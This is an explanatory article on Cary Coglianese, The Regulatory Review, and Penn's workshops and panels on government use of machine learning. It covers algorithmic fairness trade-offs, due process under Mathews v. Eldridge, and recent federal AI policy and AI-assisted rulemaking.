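# Cary Coglianese, The Regulatory Review and Penn's AI governance events

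## Coglianese's role at The Regulatory Review and the Penn Program on Regulation

Cary Coglianese is the Edward B. Shils Professor of Law and a professor of political science at the University of Pennsylvania. He studies government regulation of businesses and individuals, including how officials write and enforce the rules. According to the Federalist Society's biography, *Cary Coglianese*, he spent a dozen years at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government before moving to Penn and was a founding editor of the journal Regulation & Governance. He directs the Penn Program on Regulation, a research and teaching program in the law school. He also advises the program's daily online publication, The Regulatory Review, which he founded as RegBlog.

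Coglianese has used the program and the publication to host debate on how much government should rely on machine learning in its own decisions and how it should regulate the AI that companies and others build and use. He has published his own views there, alongside those of people who disagree with him.

### Agencies, rules, cases and machine learning

Most of this debate concerns administrative agencies. An administrative agency is a government body, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency, that makes rules and decides cases under powers given by a legislature. Rulemaking is how an agency issues binding general rules. In the United States, an agency usually has to publish a draft and take public comments before finishing a rule. Coglianese (2021) told a Harvard seminar that the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its rule about net neutrality (whether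 internet providers must treat all traffic alike). Adjudication is an agency's decision in an individual case, such as whether a person qualifies for disability benefits.

Machine learning is software that finds patterns in data and uses them to predict or decide, without a person writing out each rule. In conventional statistical work, an analyst chooses which variables matter and what mathematical form links them. Coglianese explained in the same talk that with machine learning, people still set the objective and train the system, but the algorithm searches for the variables and form. The result is often hard to explain in terms of cause and effect, even for the officials who rely on it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, uses machine learning to help code reports of workplace injuries.

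### The Penn Program on Regulation

The Penn Program on Regulation's *Hyper Text* (2026) lists Coglianese as program director, and its site map has headings for research, teaching, events and news. Teaching covers law students and executive education. The resources include pages on electronic rulemaking, what makes a regulator excellent, and the Optimizing Government Project, Penn's earlier work on machine learning in the public sector. The program also sponsors The Regulatory Review.

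Coglianese is also one of the members from outside government of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on good procedure. He chairs its committee on rulemaking, according to the *Contributors* page of Race and Regulation, a podcast he hosts. He wrote a report for the Conference on government use of machine learning, and it adopted recommendations on the subject in December 2020. The connection also matters for The Regulatory Review, which regularly runs multi-part series on the Conference's recommendations.

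### From RegBlog to The Regulatory Review

Sources give three different launch dates. The program's page, Penn Program on Regulation's *The Regulatory Review*, gives 2009. In January 2010, The Faculty Lounge's *Welcome to the Blawgosphere* (2010), a notice on a law professors' blog, announced that the program was launching RegBlog to track regulatory developments around the world. Jonathan Mincer, the first student editor-in-chief, wrote in The Regulatory Review's *The Student Side of RegBlog* (2016) that it was unveiled in April 2011.

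These are most likely stages of one project. In The Regulatory Review's *Ten Years of Regulatory Guidance* (2020), Coglianese recalled that RegBlog began as an add-on feature in the software behind the program's website. He occasionally uploaded regulatory news, and a research assistant, Robert Jackel, wrote many of the earliest pieces. Mincer then proposed a much more ambitious plan and recruited other students. Under Mincer, the publication moved to its own platform and began publishing new material every weekday.

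The Regulatory Review took its present name in April 2017. In the announcement (The Regulatory Review, 2017), Coglianese and Kim Kirschenbaum, then the editor-in-chief, explained that the word "blog" had never conveyed how much selection and editing went into each essay. They also said the publication aimed to offer a neutral space where people with opposed views on regulation could argue fully and respectfully, an aim that bears on its AI coverage. As evidence, they cited essays on regulatory capture (regulators serving the industries they oversee) by Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican.

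### What Coglianese does and what the students do

Coglianese's claim to be the founder is solid. He wrote that he "launched RegBlog" in The Regulatory Review's *Teaching Regulatory Law Through Online Publishing* (2016), and the 2017 announcement also identifies him as the founder. On the publication's tenth anniversary, he credited its success entirely to the students and described his own part as guidance.

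The 2016 essay shows how much work that guidance involved. Coglianese had built the publication around a yearlong seminar, Regulatory Law and Policy. He divided the class into two groups, which handed in papers of up to 1,000 words on alternating weeks. Students picked their own subjects or used ideas from him or the editorial board. He graded and commented on each paper. Every paper also went to the senior editors, third-year students whom the previous year's board had chosen in a competition. The editors met weekly to decide which papers to invite for publication, then worked with the writers on revisions. They also selected, edited and produced everything else that appeared. Coglianese read every essay his students published and warned colleagues who might copy the model that it took a great deal of an instructor's time.

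Students run The Regulatory Review, and Coglianese teaches and advises them. The current masthead, The Regulatory Review's *Staff*, lists 46 student editors and writers, from the editor-in-chief, Sean Lonergan, to six staff writers, and two faculty advisors, Coglianese and Matthew Wiener. Older biographies that call Coglianese "the" faculty advisor are therefore out of date. In The Regulatory Review's *Congratulating TRR's 2025-2026 Editorial Board*, which marked the end of the academic year in May 2026, the editors called him "a faculty advisor" and Wiener his co-advisor. On the same occasion, Coglianese put the year's output at 365 pieces.

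Coglianese also writes for The Regulatory Review, which creates some tension between his roles. When he submits an essay, law students edit the work of a professor at their own school who directs the program that sponsors them. A standing disclaimer on the publication's *About Us* page makes authors solely responsible for their opinions. This separates his views from the publication's but does not change the editing relationship. Nearly everything known about the division of labor comes from Coglianese or from students and alumni, often writing for an anniversary or a graduation. Their accounts agree on the facts, but their praise for the publication's quality and neutrality deserves more caution.

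### How AI reaches the publication

Pieces about AI arrive in several formats, and they differ in who is speaking.

- Contributor essays come from academics, officials, lawyers and advocates, who argue for a position of their own. The guidelines in The Regulatory Review's *Contributor Submissions* ask for about 750 to 1,000 words, with links in place of footnotes, and they welcome replies to earlier essays.
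- Students write the staff essays. Many of these summarize one piece of scholarship for a general reader, and the one-line summary often begins "Scholar argues". Sam Heavner, a student editor, wrote one in April 2026 about a scholar's case for disclosing generative AI in commercial art.
- A Saturday Seminar gathers the work of several scholars on a single topic. One in July 2026 dealt with AI companions, chatbots that people use for company.
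- A Sunday Spotlight is an interview with one expert. Coglianese himself was the subject on August 9, 2026, in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Excellence in a Dynamic World* (2026), where new technologies came up as a current challenge for regulators.
- A series runs over several days, with different authors on a common theme. AI may be only one part of it: a June 2025 series on the Administrative Conference's recommendations included an essay on AI tools in regulatory enforcement.

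Coglianese's views can be found in the essays and interviews that carry his name. A student's summary of someone else's article is evidence of what the editors found worth reading, but not of what he thinks.

The Regulatory Review's machine-readable index lists 199 posts from January 1 to August 11, 2026, excluding the weekly news digests. Of these, 28, or about one in seven, mention AI, artificial intelligence or algorithms in the title or one-line summary. They are 3 of the 30 Saturday Seminars, 2 of the 16 Sunday Spotlights, and 23 essays by contributors and students. The count is approximate because a website plug-in generates the index automatically and not in strict date order, so some posts may be missing.

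Counting by keyword is also crude. It includes an essay on which level of government decides where AI data centers go, and it misses an interview on autonomous vehicles because neither the title nor the summary mentions AI. A count by topic would probably be somewhat higher.

The subjects include medical AI and algorithms that decide on health coverage, state AI laws and federal attempts to limit them, AI companions, the European Union's rules, and legal alignment, which is the use of legal principles to teach AI systems how to behave. There are also essays on India's AI policy and AI agents that shop for consumers.

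Coglianese founded The Regulatory Review and directs the Penn Program on Regulation, which publishes it, but he wrote only one of the 28. By this measure, he contributes very little of its writing about AI.

### Coglianese's own AI essays

His contributions were more frequent a few years earlier. His author page, The Regulatory Review's *Cary Coglianese*, lists twelve essays through April 2025. Four are about AI, two on automated decisions by government and two on how to govern the technology. Several of his AI essays on the site shorten or reprint work he first published in the TechREG Chronicle, which covers technology regulation, in an American Bar Association newsletter, in the scholarly journal Daedalus, or with Bloomberg Law.

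Coglianese's March 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, opens by describing the kind of person who will answer any question with complete certainty, then turns to taxi rides on which he has met such people. His post *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* opens with the same description, with a few words changed. He wrote the post for a symposium at Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, on AI and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make rules and decide cases.

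Outside contributors to The Regulatory Review face a stricter rule and must confirm that a submission has not appeared anywhere else, although they may republish it later with a link back. Coglianese, at least on AI, has mostly used the publication to present short versions of existing work to officials, lawyers and students who may not read law journals.

When one of Coglianese's essays condenses a journal article, the two should not count as separate support for the same claim. At around 1,000 words, the essay will also leave out most of the article's evidence and many of its qualifications, so a critic who responds only to the essay may raise an objection that Coglianese addressed at greater length elsewhere.

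## Penn's workshops and panels on AI, 2016 to 2026

During the 2016–2017 academic year, the Optimizing Government Project held seven workshops at Penn's law school on how government could use machine learning and what could go wrong. According to The Regulatory Review's *Optimizing Government*, Coglianese and Richard Berk, a Penn criminologist and statistician, established the project, and Jeremy Sklaroff, a student in law and business, directed it. The project's home page credits Coglianese with initiating and leading it in collaboration with other faculty, and its leadership page lists all three. The Fels Policy Research Initiative, which Penn launched in 2016 to give its policy research more visibility and influence, funded the project.

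The series outgrew its original plan. Aaron Roth, the computer scientist who gave the first talk, announced only four seminars in a blog post, *Semester on Fairness and Algorithms at Penn* (2016). The fourth was to be a keynote by Ed Felten, then the deputy chief technology officer of the United States, but he does not appear on the final list of speakers. The project added three workshops in 2017.

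| Date | Workshop | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| September 22, 2016 | What is Machine Learning (and Why Might it be Unfair)? | Aaron Roth, Richard Berk |
| October 6, 2016 | What is Fair and Equal Treatment? | Nancy Hirschmann, Samuel Freeman, Seth Kreimer |
| November 3, 2016 | Fairness and Performance Trade-Offs in Machine Learning | Michael Kearns, Sandra Mayson |
| December 9, 2016 | Regulating Robo-Advisors Across the Financial Services Industry | Tom Baker, Benedict Dellaert |
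| February 20, 2017 | For the People, By the Robots? Democratic Governance in a Machine-Learning Era | Helen Nissenbaum, John Mikhail, David Robinson |
| March 21, 2017 | Can Technology be Democratic? Transparency and Accountability in Machine Learning | Andrew Selbst, Sorelle Friedler |
| April 11, 2017 | Big Data and Government: Meeting the Real-World Challenges | Dennis Culhane, Stephen Goldsmith, Cary Coglianese |

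Coglianese moderated at least four of the sessions and spoke at the last one. In October 2017, The Regulatory Review ran a report on each workshop. Its staff writers condensed sessions of 80 or 90 minutes into short essays, so they probably left out some of the speakers' caveats.

### How unfairness gets into a prediction

Roth told the first workshop that machine learning is mostly statistics, with an emphasis on predicting new cases. A rule that memorizes past cases makes no errors on them but can fail badly on anyone new. Designers therefore limit the algorithm to fairly simple rules, and they need more data if they want to allow complex ones. Roth gave four ways in which the results can be unfair even if nobody intends it, which Eric Schlabs reported in The Regulatory Review's *The Usefulness—and Possible Dangers—of Machine Learning* (2017):

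- The data may carry an existing bias. A tool for predicting crime has to learn from arrests, because no one has a full record of who committed crimes, and police may arrest members of some groups more readily.
- A lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. If it wrongly rejects a group, it never sees the evidence that would correct the mistake.
- The same measurement can mean different things in different groups. If wealthy families pay for SAT tutors, a poorer applicant with a lower score may be just as likely to repay a loan.
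- There are fewer records about minorities, so predictions about them tend to be less accurate.

Roth's slides, posted as *What is Machine Learning?* (2023), give a numerical example of the lending problem. Two types of applicant each repay half the time, but the bank does not know this. It starts by treating every possible repayment rate as equally likely. Each day, it lends to the type with the higher expected rate. After p repayments and d defaults, a type's expected rate is (p + 1)/(p + d + 2), so both types start at 1/2.

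Suppose the first borrower is of type 1 and defaults. The estimate for type 1 drops to 1/3, and the bank switches to type 2. The estimate for type 2 moves up and down with each loan but tends toward the true rate of 1/2. As long as it stays above 1/3, the bank never lends to type 1 again. One unlucky loan can shut out a group of equally good borrowers, even though the bank made the best available choice every day.

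Kearns, another Penn computer scientist, took up this problem at the third workshop. As Leah Wong reported in The Regulatory Review's *Experts Weigh in on Fairness and Performance Trade-Offs in Machine Learning* (2017), he defined unfairness as choosing a less qualified person over a more qualified one. Once an algorithm can identify the most qualified person, it can meet this definition without any loss of performance. While it is still learning, it must choose between exploitation, picking whoever looks best so far, and exploration, trying others to find out more. Kearns used Uber drivers as his example. Ratings may reflect passengers' racial biases or the hours a driver works, and a company that sends rides only to the top-rated drivers will not find this out. Building fairness into the learning process is possible but may slow it down.

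Berk argued at the first workshop that making an algorithm fairer often reduces its accuracy, and that people must decide how much accuracy to give up before anyone designs it. Roth replied that such choices are not new. A judge who convicts more readily punishes more of the guilty and more of the innocent, he said. Nobody can measure that tradeoff in a judge's decisions, but people can see it in an algorithm. Both hoped this would lead to more open discussion and more consistent decisions.

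Later researchers have disputed how widely Berk's trade-off applies. Aupperlee (2021) reports in *Machine Learning Can Be Fair and Accurate* that Carnegie Mellon researchers challenged the assumption of a trade-off in public policy decisions. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, argues in a draft paper that there is no demonstrable general trade-off, and that fairer algorithms often predict better in hiring. Roth's SAT example also supports this view, because separate rules for tutored and untutored applicants would be both fairer and more accurate. But if the two groups differ by race and the law forbids the algorithm to consider race, it cannot use separate rules. Officials should therefore not assume that Berk's trade-off exists in every setting, although it does in some.

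### When two measures of fairness conflict

A trade-off between different kinds of fairness is harder to escape. Mayson, a law professor, illustrated it with COMPAS, a tool that courts across the country used to guide bail, sentencing and parole decisions. ProPublica, a news organization, analyzed the tool's results and concluded that its scores were racially biased. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, analyzed the same results and answered that the tool simply gave higher scores to any group with higher rates of reoffending. Mayson said they disagreed because any prediction has several measures of fairness, and the two sides had emphasized different ones.

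This example is hypothetical and does not come from the workshop. A tool flags people as likely to reoffend in two groups of 1,000. Half of group A and a fifth of group B go on to reoffend. In both groups, 80% of the tool's flags are correct, and it flags 80% of the people who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases caught | 400 | 160 |
| All flags | 500 | 200 |
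| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| People who are not true cases | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who would not reoffend but are flagged anyway, out of everyone who would not reoffend. It is four times as high in group A as in group B. This happens because 80% accuracy means one false alarm for every four correct flags. Group A has more people who would reoffend, so it has more of both. It also has fewer people who would not reoffend, so the false alarms are spread over fewer people.

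The false positive rate equals the share of true cases caught, times the ratio of wrong to correct flags, times the ratio of true cases to everyone else. The first two numbers are 0.8 and 0.25 in both groups, and the third is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B.

The designers could bring group A's rate down to 5%, but the groups would then differ on another measure. If they kept 80% of flags correct, the tool could catch only 100 of group A's 500 true cases. If they kept catching 400, about 94% of group A's flags would be correct, so a flag would mean something different in each group. A better algorithm would not remove the conflict unless it made no false alarms or the groups had the same share of true cases. Roth's point about arrests also applies here, because part of the gap between the groups may come from policing if the "true cases" are really arrests.

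US discrimination law has a similar tension. Mayson distinguished disparate treatment, or intentionally treating similar people differently, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others. An algorithm that avoids disparate treatment may still produce disparate impact. In the illustration, a stricter cutoff for group A would reduce that group's false alarms, but it would also treat people differently because of their group.

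### Whether government owes people a reason

The second workshop considered what equality and fairness require of a government that uses such tools. According to Schlabs's *Machine Learning's Implications for Fairness and Justice* (2017) in The Regulatory Review, the political scientist Hirschmann argued that treating like people alike is too simple a standard, because an employer that ignored every difference between men and women would offer no pregnancy leave. She wanted algorithms to find detailed patterns instead of relying on broad generalizations about minorities, and urged computer scientists to work with ethnographers and anthropologists.

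Freeman, a philosopher, distinguished three kinds of justice. Formal justice means applying a rule the same way to everyone it covers. Substantive justice concerns whether the rule itself respects people as equals. Procedural justice concerns methods that tend to reach correct decisions without violating anyone's rights. The main potential benefit of machine learning is more correct decisions. In his slides, *Justice, Fairness, Equality and Machine Learning* (2023), Freeman added that a democracy must give citizens reasons they can understand for its use of force, and he asked whether "rule-making by robot" could provide such reasons.

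Kreimer, a constitutional lawyer, tested machine learning against three elements of equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that government will treat similar people alike. He thought it satisfied the ban on arbitrary power, because an algorithm follows a method. It was harder to reconcile with the duty to justify distinctions publicly, because "the algorithm said so" is not a reason a citizen can argue with. It could also violate the requirement that majorities bear the burdens they impose, if its errors fell mainly on minorities. Leaving race out of the data would not guarantee equal protection, because the algorithm might use other facts that correlate with race, such as a criminal record.

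At the fifth workshop, Nissenbaum, who studies information and technology, returned to the problem of reasons. As Sarah Kramer reported in The Regulatory Review's *Should Robots Make Law?* (2017), Nissenbaum warned that officials may not know which factors an algorithm relied on, and asked who is responsible when "it's the computer's fault". Mikhail, a law professor, replied that human judgment is often just as hard to understand. Many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway train from five people toward one but would not push someone in front of it to save the same five, and they often cannot explain the difference.

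Mikhail's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks only machines are opaque, but it does not fully answer Freeman. A court can require an official to state reasons and then judge whether they justify the decision, even if nobody knows what the official was thinking.

Robinson, a technology policy consultant, offered a partial solution. Government can sometimes show that it applied the same rule to everyone without revealing the rule, which it may need to keep secret in tax enforcement. In Freeman's terms, this would prove formal justice but not substantive justice. Robinson also warned that software applies rules rigidly where law often leaves room for judgment, and that lawyers and officials may not feel able to question numbers. Someone suing under the Equal Protection Clause must also prove discriminatory intent, which is hard to do when a program made the decision. Mikhail speculated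 that courts might come to accept proof of unequal effects alone. He also said courts might find that Congress never meant agencies to delegate their rulemaking power to machines.

The sixth workshop produced more practical proposals, which Katie Cramer described in The Regulatory Review's *How Can We Reveal Bias in Computer Algorithms?* (2017). Selbst, a lawyer, argued that a general duty to explain is not enough when a system's decisions have no intuitive reason. He wanted agencies to answer three separate questions:

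- What happened in this person's case? US credit law already requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal.
- How does the system reach decisions? The European Union's data protection regulation, which was due to take effect in May 2018, required "meaningful information about the logic".
- Why did the designers build in the assumptions and values that they did?

Selbst cited existing laws as partial models for the first two questions but not for the third, the one closest to what Freeman and Kreimer wanted.

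Friedler, a computer scientist, explained how auditors can look for bias without an intuitive explanation. They can remove one variable, such as income, and see how much the decisions change. They can also test for indirect influence, where one variable stands in for another. When Amazon selected zip codes for same-day delivery, it left out predominantly Black neighborhoods in Boston, Chicago and New York. Such audits could find the substitutes for race that worried Kreimer, but officials would still have to decide which of them are acceptable.

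### Using algorithms and regulating them

The last workshop looked at a system already in use. In 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, adopted a tool that uses government records to score the risk to a child. Caseworkers use the score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Culhane, a social policy professor who worked with the county but had no part in building the tool, said that under the old system four out of five child deaths had involved children whom staff had screened out. He reported early signs of much better accuracy and far fewer false positives, according to The Regulatory Review's *How Machine Learning Can Improve Public Sector Services* (2017), but further research was still under way. The records included justice data, so Roth's warning about arrests also applies to the tool.

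Culhane also said that the county had consulted the public while planning and testing the tool, and that some residents came to think it would be unethical not to use it. Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, wanted machines to take over routine work so that public employees could use more judgment. He estimated that robots could handle more than 60% of calls to 311, the number for city services. Coglianese argued that such tools fit "comfortably" within existing law, especially if they only assist a human decision-maker.

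Unlike the others in the series, the fourth workshop dealt with private algorithms. Baker, a law professor, and Dellaert, a professor from Erasmus University Rotterdam, discussed "robo-advisors", programs that recommend health insurance, retirement plans and other financial products. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Robots that Help Us Decide*, Paul Stephan described their advice to regulators who lack technical staff. Such regulators should start by asking firms which data the program uses, how it weighs a customer's age or tolerance for risk, and how it presents the options. They could add more demanding checks as their skills improve. Baker and Dellaert also suggested contests to find the algorithms that produce the best results for consumers, with cash prizes for whoever designs the best contest.

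### AI Month and the April 2025 workshop

Penn's more recent AI events are spread across the university. Many take place during AI Month, which Penn held for the third time in April 2026. That year's program ranged from medicine to the arts and sciences, and the Penn Program on Regulation also worked with Penn's Water Center on a water policy forum, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Previewing University-wide programming for Penn’s third annual AI Month* (2026).

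Coglianese spoke at the Penn AI Governance Workshop on April 4, 2025, but other Penn bodies organized it. Perry World House's *Exploring the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the hosts as Perry World House (Penn's global policy center), two Wharton AI groups, the engineering school, and the law school's Center for Technology, Innovation and Competition. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's program lists Coglianese on a panel about AI oversight with two computer scientists and a statistician.

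Perry World House's account reports that the speakers generally agreed that government trails the technology, but it does not include Coglianese's remarks. Radha Plumb, a former head of AI at the US Department of Defense, gave the keynote. She distinguished AI for fighting wars from AI for logistics and personnel, where the military faces much the same problems as companies and universities.

### The April 2026 panel on the White House framework

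On April 29, 2026, the Penn Program on Regulation and Penn Washington, the university's center in the capital, hosted an online panel on federal AI policy. Coglianese moderated. The speakers announced in the Warren Center's *Trump’s AI Policy Framework* (2026) were Ioana Marinescu of the School of Social Policy & Practice, Jennifer Rothman and Christopher Yoo of the law school, and Kevin Werbach of Wharton. All five were Penn faculty, so the panel included nobody from the White House or a state government. There appears to be no written account of what they said.

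Their subject was the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of requests to Congress released on March 20 that has no legal force of its own. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* (2026), an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, traces the White House framework to a December 2025 executive order that called for recommendations on a uniform national policy.

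The White House framework would have existing agencies handle AI in their own fields, alongside industry-led standards, rather than create a new federal rulemaking body. Congress would open federal datasets for training AI and set up regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to check users' ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The framework would also protect households from higher electricity bills caused by new data centers, and protect people from unauthorized digital copies of their voice or likeness. The White House believes that training AI on copyrighted work is lawful but would leave the question to the courts. It would also bar federal officials from pressuring AI companies to change content for partisan reasons. For workers, it proposes training and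 research instead of regulation.

Under the final part, Congress would preempt, or override, state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could not regulate the development of AI or penalize developers for a third party's illegal use of their models. They would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers, and their control over how state government uses AI.

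By June 2026, the Penn Program on Regulation was promoting an October 1 discussion in Washington about the nation's finances, not AI.

### The Pennsylvania study

Coglianese and Berk have also served together outside Penn, on a 20-person committee that advised Pennsylvania's Joint State Government Commission, the legislature's bipartisan research agency, on a 389-page study of AI. The state House ordered the study in a 2023 resolution, according to Pennsylvania House Republican Caucus' *Gaydos Responds to State AI Report, Highlights Role in Shaping Responsible Policy* (2026). The commission released it in January 2026, as City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported.

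The study covers government, health care, education and law enforcement, among other fields. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn professors advise state-wide guidance on AI regulation* (2026) describes several of the study's recommendations. The governor's administration would appoint a chief AI officer to coordinate the state's strategy. Companies would disclose what data they collect, use only what a transaction requires, and delete it afterward. Schools would look for evidence that an AI tool helps students before adopting it. Any law on AI would require a review three to five years after taking effect.

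The limits on data address Nissenbaum's 2017 concern that machine learning needs large amounts of personal information. They could make some predictions less accurate, or leave auditors without the records they need to look for bias. Berk told the newspaper that the committee could offer only "a snapshot" of a fast-changing technology, which is the main reason for the required reviews. Coglianese praised the study's emphasis on "care and vigilance". Because 20 people advised on the study, no single recommendation is good evidence of what either professor thinks.

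If Congress adopted the White House's framework, Pennsylvania could still follow the study's advice on how its own agencies use AI, but the proposed rules for private companies would be more open to legal challenge. Courts might have to decide whether a limit on data collection is ordinary consumer protection or an undue burden on AI.

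## Should government let machines decide?

Coglianese thinks government should let machines decide when an agency can show that the machines do better than the officials they would replace. He made this case in four essays in The Regulatory Review between 2022 and 2024. In 2026, after federal staff had begun asking chatbots which contracts and grants to cancel, he explained what an agency must do before it can lawfully rely on a chatbot's answers.

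### Comparing machines with actual officials

In The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Antitrust Regulator* (2023), Coglianese wrote that regulators need assurance that an AI tool will outperform the status quo, not that it will work perfectly. The status quo mostly means people. Officials can be biased and inconsistent, and some claimants wait years for a decision. Algorithms can be biased too, but in The Regulatory Review's *Empathy in an Automated State* (2022), he argued that designers can adjust an algorithm mathematically more easily than anyone can rid officials of unconscious prejudices.

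Under the conditions in the 2023 essay, an agency must be able to state the tool's goal in mathematically precise terms and have plenty of current, relevant data. It must also audit the tool and keep some expertise in-house, even if contractors build it. Coglianese cited a study suggesting that machine learning could improve environmental regulators' detection of water pollution violators by 600%. Choosing whom to inspect fits his conditions well because the goal is clear and each inspection shows whether the prediction was right.

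Coglianese also argues that most existing law can accommodate an automated state, his term for a government in which digital systems do much of the rulemaking and adjudication that officials do now. In *Building Empathy Into an Automated State* (The Regulatory Review, March 2024), he pointed out that agencies have long relied on machines. He described a responsible automated state as the culmination of administrative law's ideal of neutral administrators carrying out the tasks that legislators give them.

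He therefore opposes a legal right to a human decision, which would entitle people to have a person, and not only a machine, decide their case. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed some form of this right. Coglianese objects that the public would have to accept all the flaws of human decisions to keep one of their virtues.

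That virtue is empathy, and Coglianese would protect it separately. Under a "right to human empathy", people facing life-altering decisions could speak to someone who listens. Automation might help by freeing civil servants from routine files to become "empathy workers". If agencies did not offer these conversations, courts could decide which interests are important enough to require them. The Supreme Court did something similar in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), when it required a hearing before officials cut off a person's welfare payments. Coglianese does not say whether the official who listens could also change the decision.

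### Huq's argument against a right to a human decision

Coglianese's other 2024 essay, *A Right to a Better Decision* in The Regulatory Review, builds on a 2020 article by Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Huq examined whether each possible justification for a right to a human decision distinguishes people from machines.

Huq argued that machines often make fewer mistakes than most human decision-makers. He said a person harmed by a flawed tool is owed a better machine decision, not a "reliably unreliable human one". He also doubted that machines are much harder to understand than people. He pointed out that government often gives no explicit reasons when police stop people on the street, the Supreme Court declines to hear cases, or legislatures pass laws that change people's lives.

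Huq did not accept that a human decision shows more respect than a machine's, either. Someone seeking welfare may face a powerful stranger who airs their flaws, judges them in a hurry and perhaps dislikes them. An impersonal machine could do less harm to their dignity. The wish for human contact may also be a habit that the next generation will not share.

Huq concluded that people should have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that takes account of due process, privacy and equality. He conceded that machines may do worse than people at fundamental choices about values. Coglianese added that people may one day demand a right to a machine decision where machines do better.

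The argument about reasons is the weakest part. Huq's examples come from areas where the law requires little explanation when a decision is made. But agencies usually have to give reasons when they make a rule or deny someone a benefit. The examples show that government need not always explain its decisions, but they don't show that it may stop giving reasons where the law now requires them.

### Disability benefits under Mathews v. Eldridge

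Coglianese's main example is a system that would import a person's electronic medical records, estimate how likely the person is to qualify for disability benefits, and approve the claim if the estimate passed a threshold. According to Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, the Social Security Administration is already centralizing its claims processing and deploying new automated tools. Such tools need not make the final decision.

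Someone who lost benefits this way could argue that the government had denied them due process, the Constitution's guarantee of fair procedure. Courts would apply the test from Mathews v. Eldridge, a 1976 Supreme Court case that was itself about disability benefits. They weigh three things:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and how much an added safeguard would reduce that risk
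- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard

In an invented example, an agency reviews 10,000 people who receive disability benefits, 8,000 of whom still qualify. Officials would wrongly cut off 800 of those 8,000. A machine would wrongly cut off 450 and correctly cut off 1,800 of the 2,000 who no longer qualify.

| Procedure | People wrongly cut off | Cost of added safeguard |
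|---|---|---|
| Officials decide | 800 | None |
| Machine decides | 450 | None |
| Machine decides, then officials hold hearings for the 1,000 people who ask | 250 | $500,000 |
| Machine decides, then an official meets all 2,250 people cut off but cannot change the result | 450 | $225,000 |

The private interest is large in every row, because people who cannot work may depend on the payments. Replacing the machine with officials would wrongly cut off another 350 people and probably cost more, so the test would not require it. But the hearings correct 200 mistakes at $2,500 each, far less than a year of benefits, so a court might well require them. The Mathews test favors an accurate machine but can still require human review of the machine's decisions.

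The meetings in the last row correct no mistakes, so they count only as an expense under the Mathews test, however much they mean to the people who attend. This is why Coglianese wants a separate right to empathy. He wrote that automation would pass the test "quite easily", and that the test gives almost no weight to listening or concern.

The result also depends on which mistakes the machine makes. Suppose the officials also wrongly keep paying 700 people, for 1,500 mistakes in all. A different machine might wrongly cut off 1,000 people and wrongly keep paying only 100. It would make 400 fewer mistakes than the officials but take benefits from 200 more people who deserve them. An agency that reported only overall accuracy would hide this.

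### Coglianese's cautions of 2026

In his March 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review on AI's overconfidence, Coglianese asked whether the head of the Environmental Protection Agency could tighten the national limit on ozone because ChatGPT recommended it. In its answer to Coglianese, ChatGPT had confidently recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60.

His answer was no. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts must set aside decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", so an agency needs, among other things, evidence and sound reasoning. The EPA would have to review ozone's effects on health, compare alternative limits, including the current one, and explain its choice.

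Agencies can validate a tool that handles thousands of similar cases by comparing its results with real outcomes or with officials' decisions. They cannot validate a tool for setting the ozone limit this way, because the EPA sets basically one national standard per pollutant, so there is no success rate to measure. Coglianese said that, "at least at the present time", the limit needs a regulatory impact analysis, which forecasts the consequences of each option. A model that could do the analysis itself, in steps that officials and judges could check, would answer much of his objection.

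He also gave a real example, in which the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump Administration's cost-cutting body, used a language model to identify Veterans Administration contracts that did not directly support patient care. The model apparently flagged contracts for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said he would never recommend that anyone run it and follow its output.

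These cautions qualify Coglianese's position but don't reverse it. In the same essay, he wrote that an agency could in theory use a validated tool even to help make policy, and that deliberately refusing one proven superior would almost certainly be arbitrary and capricious. His 2023 conditions already ruled out giving a machine a question like the ozone limit, which has no mathematically precise goal, but chatbots create a new danger because they will answer such questions anyway.

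He was also relaxed about routine uses at a July 27, 2026 panel sponsored by the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards, a left-leaning alliance of groups concerned with regulation. According to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, he recalled that contractors used to photocopy public comments, clip them out and sort them by hand, work that software now does quickly and "rather effectively". Jonathan Walter, of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, warned that officials could just as easily tell the software to ignore any comment that mentioned race or gender. Officials can check the sorting by reading a sample, but outsiders would need to know what the software had been told to detect such filtering.

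### AI-assisted deregulation

The Trump Administration has gone well beyond using AI to sort comments. In 2025, DOGE proposed using it to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026, and promised to save "93% of Man Hours", according to a post on Notice & Comment. DOGE expected a flood of proposals that fall, but it had not arrived when the post appeared.

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and said, "We want good enough." At a demonstration in December, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. One employee recalled that the sample it produced seemed to lack the text of the regulation. The department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was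 still unpublished at the time.

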